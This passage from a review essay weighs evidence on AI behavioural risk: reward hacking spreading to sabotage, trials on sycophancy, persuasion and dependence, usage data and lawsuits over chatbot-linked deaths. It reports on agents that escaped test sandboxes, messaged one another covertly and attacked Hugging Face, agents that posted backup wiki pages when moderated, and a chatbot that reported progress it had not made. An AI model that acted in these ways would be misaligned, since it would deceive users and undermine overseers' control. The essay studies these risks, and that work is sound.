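An earlier and more tentative paper by the same researchers, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), compared the direction for sycophancy with those for human personality traits in small models and found that extraversion was the closest match. That fits poorly with the idea that sycophancy is excessive agreeableness, though similarity between directions doesn't show that one trait causes the other.

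If sycophancy has several sources, a single score could fall while one of them remained. The source might also affect whether sycophancy grows into tampering, since seeking approval seems closer to gaming a reward than wanting to keep a conversation pleasant does. Training each tendency separately and then looking for tampering could test this, but none of these experiments did that.

### Why a habit spreads

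Reward-seeking is a plausible link between small and large faults. OpenAI compares it to a medical program that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The program scores well on familiar images, but for the wrong reason. A reward-seeking model likewise scores well by aiming for the grader's approval, whether that approval is its final goal or a means to another.

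In work from July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research compared copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Copies from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often. The test is artificial, but comparing copies from one run is a strong design because so much else stays constant.

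*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) explains mathematically why traits spread in reinforcement learning. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. As a simplified example, suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader wants can each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

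This seems to conflict with MacDiarmid's finding that more varied safety training helped. Both results can hold if variety strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded across all the training environments. Variety should then help honesty spread when graders consistently reward honest work, but help reward-seeking spread when the graders can be fooled in similar ways. If so, merely adding more environments would not fix the problem for a developer whose graders can be fooled.

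### What carries over

The best evidence that small faults grow concerns cheating during reinforcement learning. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the model moved from gaming its rewards to sabotage, and preventing the cheating prevented the other misbehaviour. Permitting the initial behaviour largely stopped it from leading to worse behaviour, both there and in Betley's experiment, so what an act implies about the model seems to matter more than the act itself. Developers could therefore reasonably treat cheating in training as an early sign of severe behavioural risk, even when the task is trivial.

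The evidence about flattery is much weaker. Denison's model went through several further steps after flattery before it tampered with anything, and it tampered in only about one in 730 trials. The studies of warmth and agreeableness link those traits to everyday mistakes, not to sabotage or evasion of oversight. None of these studies shows that a chatbot that learned only to flatter people became a danger to its developers.

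How often small faults grow in real products still has to be inferred from experiments. In these, researchers supplied the hints, chose environments with loopholes or wrote the bad examples, then looked for trouble where they expected it. A developer who closes loopholes as they turn up may never see the same result. Estimating the risk in practice would require records of how often models cheated in ordinary training runs, whether anyone noticed, and what the finished models did.

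## Experiments on people: flattery, persuasion, dependence and misuse

A flattering answer in a test doesn't show how such answers affect people. To find that out, researchers run randomised trials, which assign each participant to a version of a chatbot by chance. Large groups formed this way start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot. The result still depends heavily on the comparison, because the same chatbot can look harmful compared with a stern critic and harmless compared with a bad advice column.

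The trials on flattery and dependence concern everyday behavioural risks. Those on persuasion are partly about misuse, since the researchers told the model to persuade people, as a propagandist would. None of the trials tests for severe risks, such as resistance to shutdown.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. When the humans took a clear side, they endorsed what the questioner had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The researchers reported that the models' rate was 48% higher on these questions and, in their headline figure, 49% higher across three sets of messages.

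A rate "48% higher" than the human rate of 39% could be about 58%, if the increase is relative, or 87%, if it is in percentage points. The paper doesn't specify which, but it almost certainly means percentage points. Its chart labels each model with the difference from the human rate, and the human rate for the second set of messages was zero, so a relative increase could not be calculated there. On that reading, the models sided with users on personal questions more than twice as often as people did.

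The 87% figure, however, excludes neutral answers and answers that help the user without commenting on the action. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 questions, or 29%. The 2025 preprint reports that when the researchers counted the excluded replies in various ways, models still endorsed users' actions far more than humans did.

The second set is weaker evidence than it looks. It consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and on average they sided with the writer 51% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Showing a bias towards the user would also require knowing how often the models condemned writers whom the community had cleared.

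The third set contains 6,560 statements about questionable actions. In one, a person considers copying a former supervisor's signature onto documents. When the models took a side, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. Two assistants checked a sample of the statements. One thought 85% of them described something harmful to affirm and the other thought 97% did, so a few of the endorsements may have been fair.

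The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the exact rates are out of date. People's reactions to flattery probably change more slowly, so the second half of the paper should stay accurate for longer.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four quarrels. They read a reply that either approved of that person's conduct or criticised it. In the third, participants described a real quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

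The table gives the average difference between people who got the approving replies and people who got the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

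Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest effect, but it came from a single conversation. About 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The main weakness is the comparison in the live chats, where the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither version had to consider the facts. The one-point gap in people's belief that they were right could have arisen because the flattering version made them more sure, because the critical version made them less sure, or both. A neutral chatbot would have helped to separate these effects, but the team left it out because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

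It is also unclear how much of the effect in the live chats was harmful. For the imagined quarrels, there was at least a public verdict that the person had behaved badly. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, and nobody heard the other side. Some participants who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments show that people's judgement shifts when a model takes sides, whichever side it takes, so it matters whether the model's choice of side fits the facts.

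Two common suggestions for reducing the harm worked poorly. Making the replies neutral and machine-like instead of warm made no significant difference to how participants judged the quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier found that training models to be warm made them endorse more false beliefs, so warmth may still do harm by changing what a model says. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system than when told it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

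After the live chats, people also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. This supports the worry that market pressure won't remove flattery that users enjoy, although nobody checked whether they came back.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Trials of persuasion have been much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

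GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more by talking with them than by giving them a 200-word argument to read. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The researchers compared several possible sources of persuasive power:

- Size: a tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- Later training: two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.
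- Instructions: telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Personal details: tailoring the arguments to the participant added only about 0.4 points.

The last result is reassuring for people who fear chatbots that can tailor their arguments to each individual. Psychological techniques also did poorly. For example, telling a model to reframe an issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than simply telling it to persuade.

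The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, but claims tended to be less accurate when there were more of them. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, an automated checker rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The checker agreed fairly closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample.

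Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. In a conversation of roughly nine minutes, it would make about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or six to seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition had about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

The falsehoods don't appear to be what persuades people. In one test, the researchers told a model to invent information, and it became slightly less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims. This makes the study relevant to behavioural risk as well as misuse, because a campaign manager who asked for a persuasive, fact-filled chatbot could get one that misleads voters without asking for lies.

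The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The difference came from ordinary updates by OpenAI, which used methods outsiders can't see. So an update could change how a model influences people even if nobody intended that.

The effects would probably be smaller in an election. The participants were paid and had agreed to talk about politics, which many people avoid. The study also measured policy opinions rather than votes. But the newest models it tested date from early 2025, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats skilled human persuaders in written conversation.

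### More manipulation, but not always more success

A model can be persuasive without being manipulative. In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, telling the model to manipulate people made manipulative replies far more common but didn't significantly increase the model's influence. The control group read cards instead of talking to a model.

The researchers also tested choices about money and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements. The table, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows how many people who initially opposed the model's side switched to it.

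| Subject | Cards | Model without manipulative instructions | Model with manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Across all subjects and outcomes, the model with manipulative instructions had significantly more influence than the model without those instructions in 3 of 12 comparisons, and the other nine showed no significant difference. Two of the three concerned health, where the model without those instructions did no better than the cards, and did worse on one measure. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model repetitive on health, and participants rated it as less helpful on that subject.

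On public policy, there is no good evidence that models that manipulated more often also succeeded more often. The gap between 46% and 49% is small, but given the number of participants, the true gain from manipulation could be as much as about nine percentage points. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate sometimes helped, but we can't tell whether more manipulation went with more success, because the automated judge counted manipulative tactics only in the public policy conversations.

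Models tended to have less influence in conversations where they appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where they disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, because the tactics were not randomly assigned. A model might turn to guilt because the participant is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

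In the finance studies, participants could invest a small bonus of about a dollar in the plan they had chosen. Between 60% and 62% did so after talking to a model, compared with 52% after reading cards. This is weak evidence about what people would do with their savings, but it is closer to real conduct than a rating on a scale.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found a clearer effect in a trial with 233 participants. People who talked to a manipulative agent moved towards harmful options significantly more than people who talked to a neutral one. But the neutral agent presumably wasn't trying to change anyone's mind, so the trial doesn't show that manipulation works better than honest persuasion. The Google DeepMind design is better for testing this because both of its models argued for a side.

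Persuasive skill seems to account for most of a model's influence on people, but Akbulut and colleagues give a reason not to treat manipulation as less important. They separate harm in the outcome from harm in the process, and hold that a model that tries to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. People who accept this have a reason to count manipulative replies for their own sake, while those who care only about outcomes should want tests on people.

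### Four weeks with a chatbot

To study dependence, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

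By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the chatbot caused either change or something else did, such as the weather or the holidays.

In the clearest randomised result, people used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. A developer can therefore increase use by about 40% by choosing an engaging voice instead of text, though from a low level.

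Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice, including the engaging one, were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice of topic. All these differences were about a tenth of a point or less on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

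Even these results aren't purely randomised, because they adjust for time spent chatting. The voices made people talk for longer, so the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. It also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because it may compare different kinds of people. Six minutes is typical with the engaging voice, but the average by text is 4.4 minutes, so someone who chats by text for six minutes may be unusually keen.

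People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and had more signs of compulsive use. Fang and colleagues controlled for people's scores at the start, so the result isn't simply due to lonely people being heavy users all along. But some people may have become lonelier during the month for another reason, such as a breakup, and then talked to the chatbot more. A trial that randomly assigned people to long or short daily use could test whether heavy use causes these effects.

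"Heavy" use is also relative here, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 27.7, far less than a devoted user of a companion app might spend. Emotional dependence was low too, at 1.45 on the five-point scale after the first week.

The trial varied voice and topic but not flattery, so it can't show that a sycophantic chatbot makes people dependent. The quarrel experiments come closest to testing this, but they measured only whether people said they wanted to return. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, reports that researchers have observed reliance among some heavy users, but it treats many of the other feared harms as hypotheses inferred from companies' incentives.

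### Rare harm, vulnerable people and long use

Many of the worst harms people fear from chatbots are too rare for trials of this size to detect. Even if nobody in a trial of 981 people came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 330, with 95% confidence. In a product with 500 million users, that would be 1.5 million people. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, researchers would need about 30,000 participants. They would need many more cases to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm.

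The persuasion experiments were large enough to include such cases, but a nine-minute chat about housing policy is unlikely to cause serious harm. Trials could be both large and long, but they would be expensive, and researchers can't ethically expose people to a chatbot that they expect to cause a breakdown.

For the same reason, trials tend to leave out the people most at risk. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Cheng and colleagues studied only low-stakes quarrels. These precautions are right, but they mean that the average effects come from people and conversations at comparatively low risk.

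Evidence is mixed on whether flattery harms vulnerable people more than others. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. Some users worried that isolated people could become attached to constant praise, and one with anxiety said the chatbot had worsened their escalating fears about illness. Yet people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought affirming replies and said that these helped. They may be mistaken, and people who felt harmed may have left the forum, so the posts aren't enough to establish whether the replies helped. They suggest, however, that an average taken from healthy volunteers could overstate or understate the harm to vulnerable people.

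Results also vary by culture. The quarrel experiments used American participants and the large persuasion study used British ones. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in outcomes between participants in India and those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Effects over years are almost entirely unknown, and one-off results are hard to extrapolate. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 10 points on an issue, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift just after each conversation would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. It would be smaller if people grew tired of the arguments, and could be much larger if they started to rely on the chatbot for their news. The published trials are too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

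### Is the evidence on misuse any stronger?

Trials that test whether AI models help people make biological weapons have to use harmless stand-in tasks. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models or with only the internet. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many people completed the core tasks.

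Randomised trials provide stronger evidence that flattery changes people's judgement than that models turn novices into capable biologists. The flattery experiments had more participants and found the effect three times, and some participants were asked about their own lives. This is a reason not to treat behavioural risk as speculative and misuse as proven.

However, a null result about help with biology goes out of date quickly. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have become far more capable since. Experiments on flattery stay informative for longer because human vanity hasn't changed. A trial of novices also measures the average effect, whereas the danger may come from one unusually able and determined person whom the model helps past a single obstacle. Experiments on flattery have a similar problem detecting rare harm.

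Both kinds of trial also measured outcomes well short of the harm itself. Someone who can complete a laboratory task would still need materials, secrecy and a wish to kill to carry out an attack. Feeling too sure of oneself after a quarrel is likewise far from ruining a friendship. Because an attack would be much worse than a ruined friendship, weaker evidence may justify more caution about misuse. That argument depends on the severity of the harms, which none of these trials measured.

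The evidence is strongest for the use of chatbots in propaganda, a kind of misuse that gets less attention than weapons. A propagandist can build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading company. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, and added a second model that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could run the small model on a laptop, where no developer's safeguards would apply.

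## Deployed systems: usage data, incidents and court cases

Records from real products cover the vulnerable people and long-term habits that trials mostly leave out. But these users were not randomly assigned to use a chatbot, so it is harder to tell what the chatbot caused. Most of the usage data and lawsuits concern everyday behavioural risks such as flattery and dependence, although the harms alleged in court include deaths. The 2026 incidents with AI agents are closer to the severe end of the range of behavioural risks.

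### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot.

Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the estimated percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. Some people belong to more than one group, so the sum of these figures would overstate the number of people affected. OpenAI reported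 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but the old percentages may no longer hold because the models and their users have changed.

The estimates count people whom an automated system flagged, and flags for rare conditions are often wrong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 users has a condition, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and that small changes in method could alter the numbers considerably.

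Even a perfect count of distressed users would not be a count of people the chatbot had harmed. People were suicidal and psychotic long before chatbots existed, and some of them now talk to ChatGPT. The harm that the chatbot causes is:

Harm caused = N × (p₁ − p₀)

Here N is the number of distressed users, p₁ is their chance of coming to serious harm when they use the chatbot, and p₀ is their chance if they had not used it. Suppose N is 1.2 million and p₀ is 1 in 1,000, so that 1,200 people would come to harm without the chatbot. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would be the same whether the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, harming 120 more people, or lowered it by a tenth, protecting 120.

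A better measure of behavioural risk is how often the model answers such people badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 65% in conversations about suicide and about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. These reductions are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 65% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. The company picked those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so failures are presumably less frequent in ordinary use.

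The clinicians who judged the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to define good conduct here. Still, the improvement suggests that a developer can change such behaviour quickly once it decides to measure it.

### Conversations that may distort people's judgement

Anthropic has looked for something closer to harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered if the person's beliefs are false, or if their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

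- Reality distortion, where the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. Claude might confirm, for example, that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgement to Claude, for instance by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner after a quarrel.

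One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Reality distortion was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were each rated severe in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations.

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software. Software made up around 40% of all use. A chatbot for personal advice might therefore have a much higher rate than one for programming.

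Reality distortion came mostly from sycophancy. A user would ask Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude would do so emphatically, and the user would build on the answer, so the distortion tended to grow over the conversation. In some cases Claude endorsed beliefs about organised surveillance or a divine mission. It seldom invented falsehoods on its own.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. They found apparent cases of users adopting a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and of users taking actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some people ended relationships because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

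Errors by the automated rater could make the figures too high or too low. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and the severe cases matter most here. The researchers say the results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

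The table shows what the two companies' rates imply at scale. Anthropic's researchers used a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, not Claude's actual traffic.

| Developer | Pattern | Rate | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
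| OpenAI | Strong emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% of conversations | 300,000 conversations a day |
| Anthropic | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Anthropic | Apparent adoption of a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |

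OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of people, based on their condition over a week, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations, based on what happened in each one, and one person may have many conversations.

### What users' ratings miss

Claude's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values, probably because those users had noticed that something was wrong.

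In the same sample, conversations with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or whether more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings.

In OpenAI's study *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), models searched ChatGPT traffic for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour when the user's mood got worse as in other conversations. In one case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and reported progress it hadn't made. In another, it helped someone write a message asking for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. Sheahan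 classed the false progress reports as misbehaviour by the model and the possible scam as misuse by the person.

The method seems well suited to faults that annoy people. It is less suited to flattery, because a user may be pleased when ChatGPT confirms a false belief. Anthropic's finding about thumbs-up ratings suggests that this is common among the conversations that matter most.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

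OpenAI learned the same thing when it trained a model partly on users' ratings. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Over the weekend it became obvious that the model was far too agreeable. Users posted examples, including one in which it congratulated a person for giving up their medication. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about a day.

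OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. The model update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, more recent data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

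This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that undeserved praise gets −1 from the main reward signal and +1 from users' ratings. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, undeserved praise earns −0.6 and training discourages it. If they make up 60%, it earns +0.2 and training encourages it.

OpenAI's update did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and user reactions were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch.

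OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company recognised that this could endanger people's mental health. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed in the few days it was in use.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about priority. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, which is a reason to require one. But OpenAI noticed the fault and reversed it within days, which supports the view that everyday faults can be dealt with after release. The quick reversal was possible partly because the flattery was so crude that users complained.

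### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Several families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that a chatbot on the app had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had released a product it knew was unsafe for children.

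In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, which Garcia had also sued, told the court that they had agreed to settle. A settlement isn't a finding either, and a jury will probably never consider the evidence.

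Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT fostered his dependence on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and it attributed his death partly to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI used "misuse" to mean breaking the terms of use, not using a model to hurt other people.

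Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The claims in his case therefore concern an earlier version of the model, which OpenAI considered acceptable and restored when it withdrew the update.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom, where it is still undecided whether the law can hold the company responsible. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. In one of the newest, a father in Lebanon alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the death of his 15-year-old son.

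State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and give examples involving suicide, violence, delusions and bad medical advice. They treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The eight suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

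### What a case can show about cause

A lawsuit can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it might come about, especially when it includes transcripts. If a chatbot told a frightened teenager not to talk to his parents, the transcript is good evidence of how the model behaved, and a court can judge whether a responsible company would have prevented it.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often chatbots cause such harm. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have discussed their feelings with it. People whom a chatbot talked out of suicide are also unlikely to appear in court records.

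What would have happened without the chatbot is equally hard to establish in a single case. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them and received help, or she might have told no one. In such a case, a chatbot could do harm by being easier to talk to than a person, even if all its replies were kind and sensible, and a test of those replies would miss this harm.

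### Agents that broke out of their tests

The cause of misbehaviour is easier to establish in a computer program than in a person, because engineers can run the program again with something changed. The most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that had both a strong capability and a bad disposition, and nobody intended harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

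The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This resembles PropensityBench, where the safe tool never works.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. Many kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The break-in did not improve their scores. This behaviour is hard to explain as an honest attempt to do the task, and it fits the research on reward-seeking fairly well.

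Some agents read the message board, recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part. One agent had doubts but went ahead after another posted an approval it had no authority to give. A test of one agent working alone could easily miss this kind of influence.

OpenAI concluded that four tendencies had contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. It called the incident a "warning shot". It also found that staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May without grasping its importance, and that the monitoring it used elsewhere did not cover these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

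OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, as developers often do in capability tests on the assumption that the model will stay within the test. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacked computer systems during the same kind of task, and found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a customer's agent would behave this way. But a company that tests dangerous capabilities without knowing the model's dispositions may cause the kind of harm it is testing for.

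### Smaller incidents

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were using the wiki to share answers to timed research tasks. When a moderator began deleting the posts, the agents put up backup pages.

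The wiki's moderator lost some time, but there is no sign of worse damage. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the episode, because it had treated misalignment as a research matter rather than a security one. Yet some of the behaviour also appeared in the attack on Hugging Face, including the unauthorised messages and the exchange of methods for getting round restrictions. The wiki posts began in May, seven weeks before the break-in, so they could have served as a warning.

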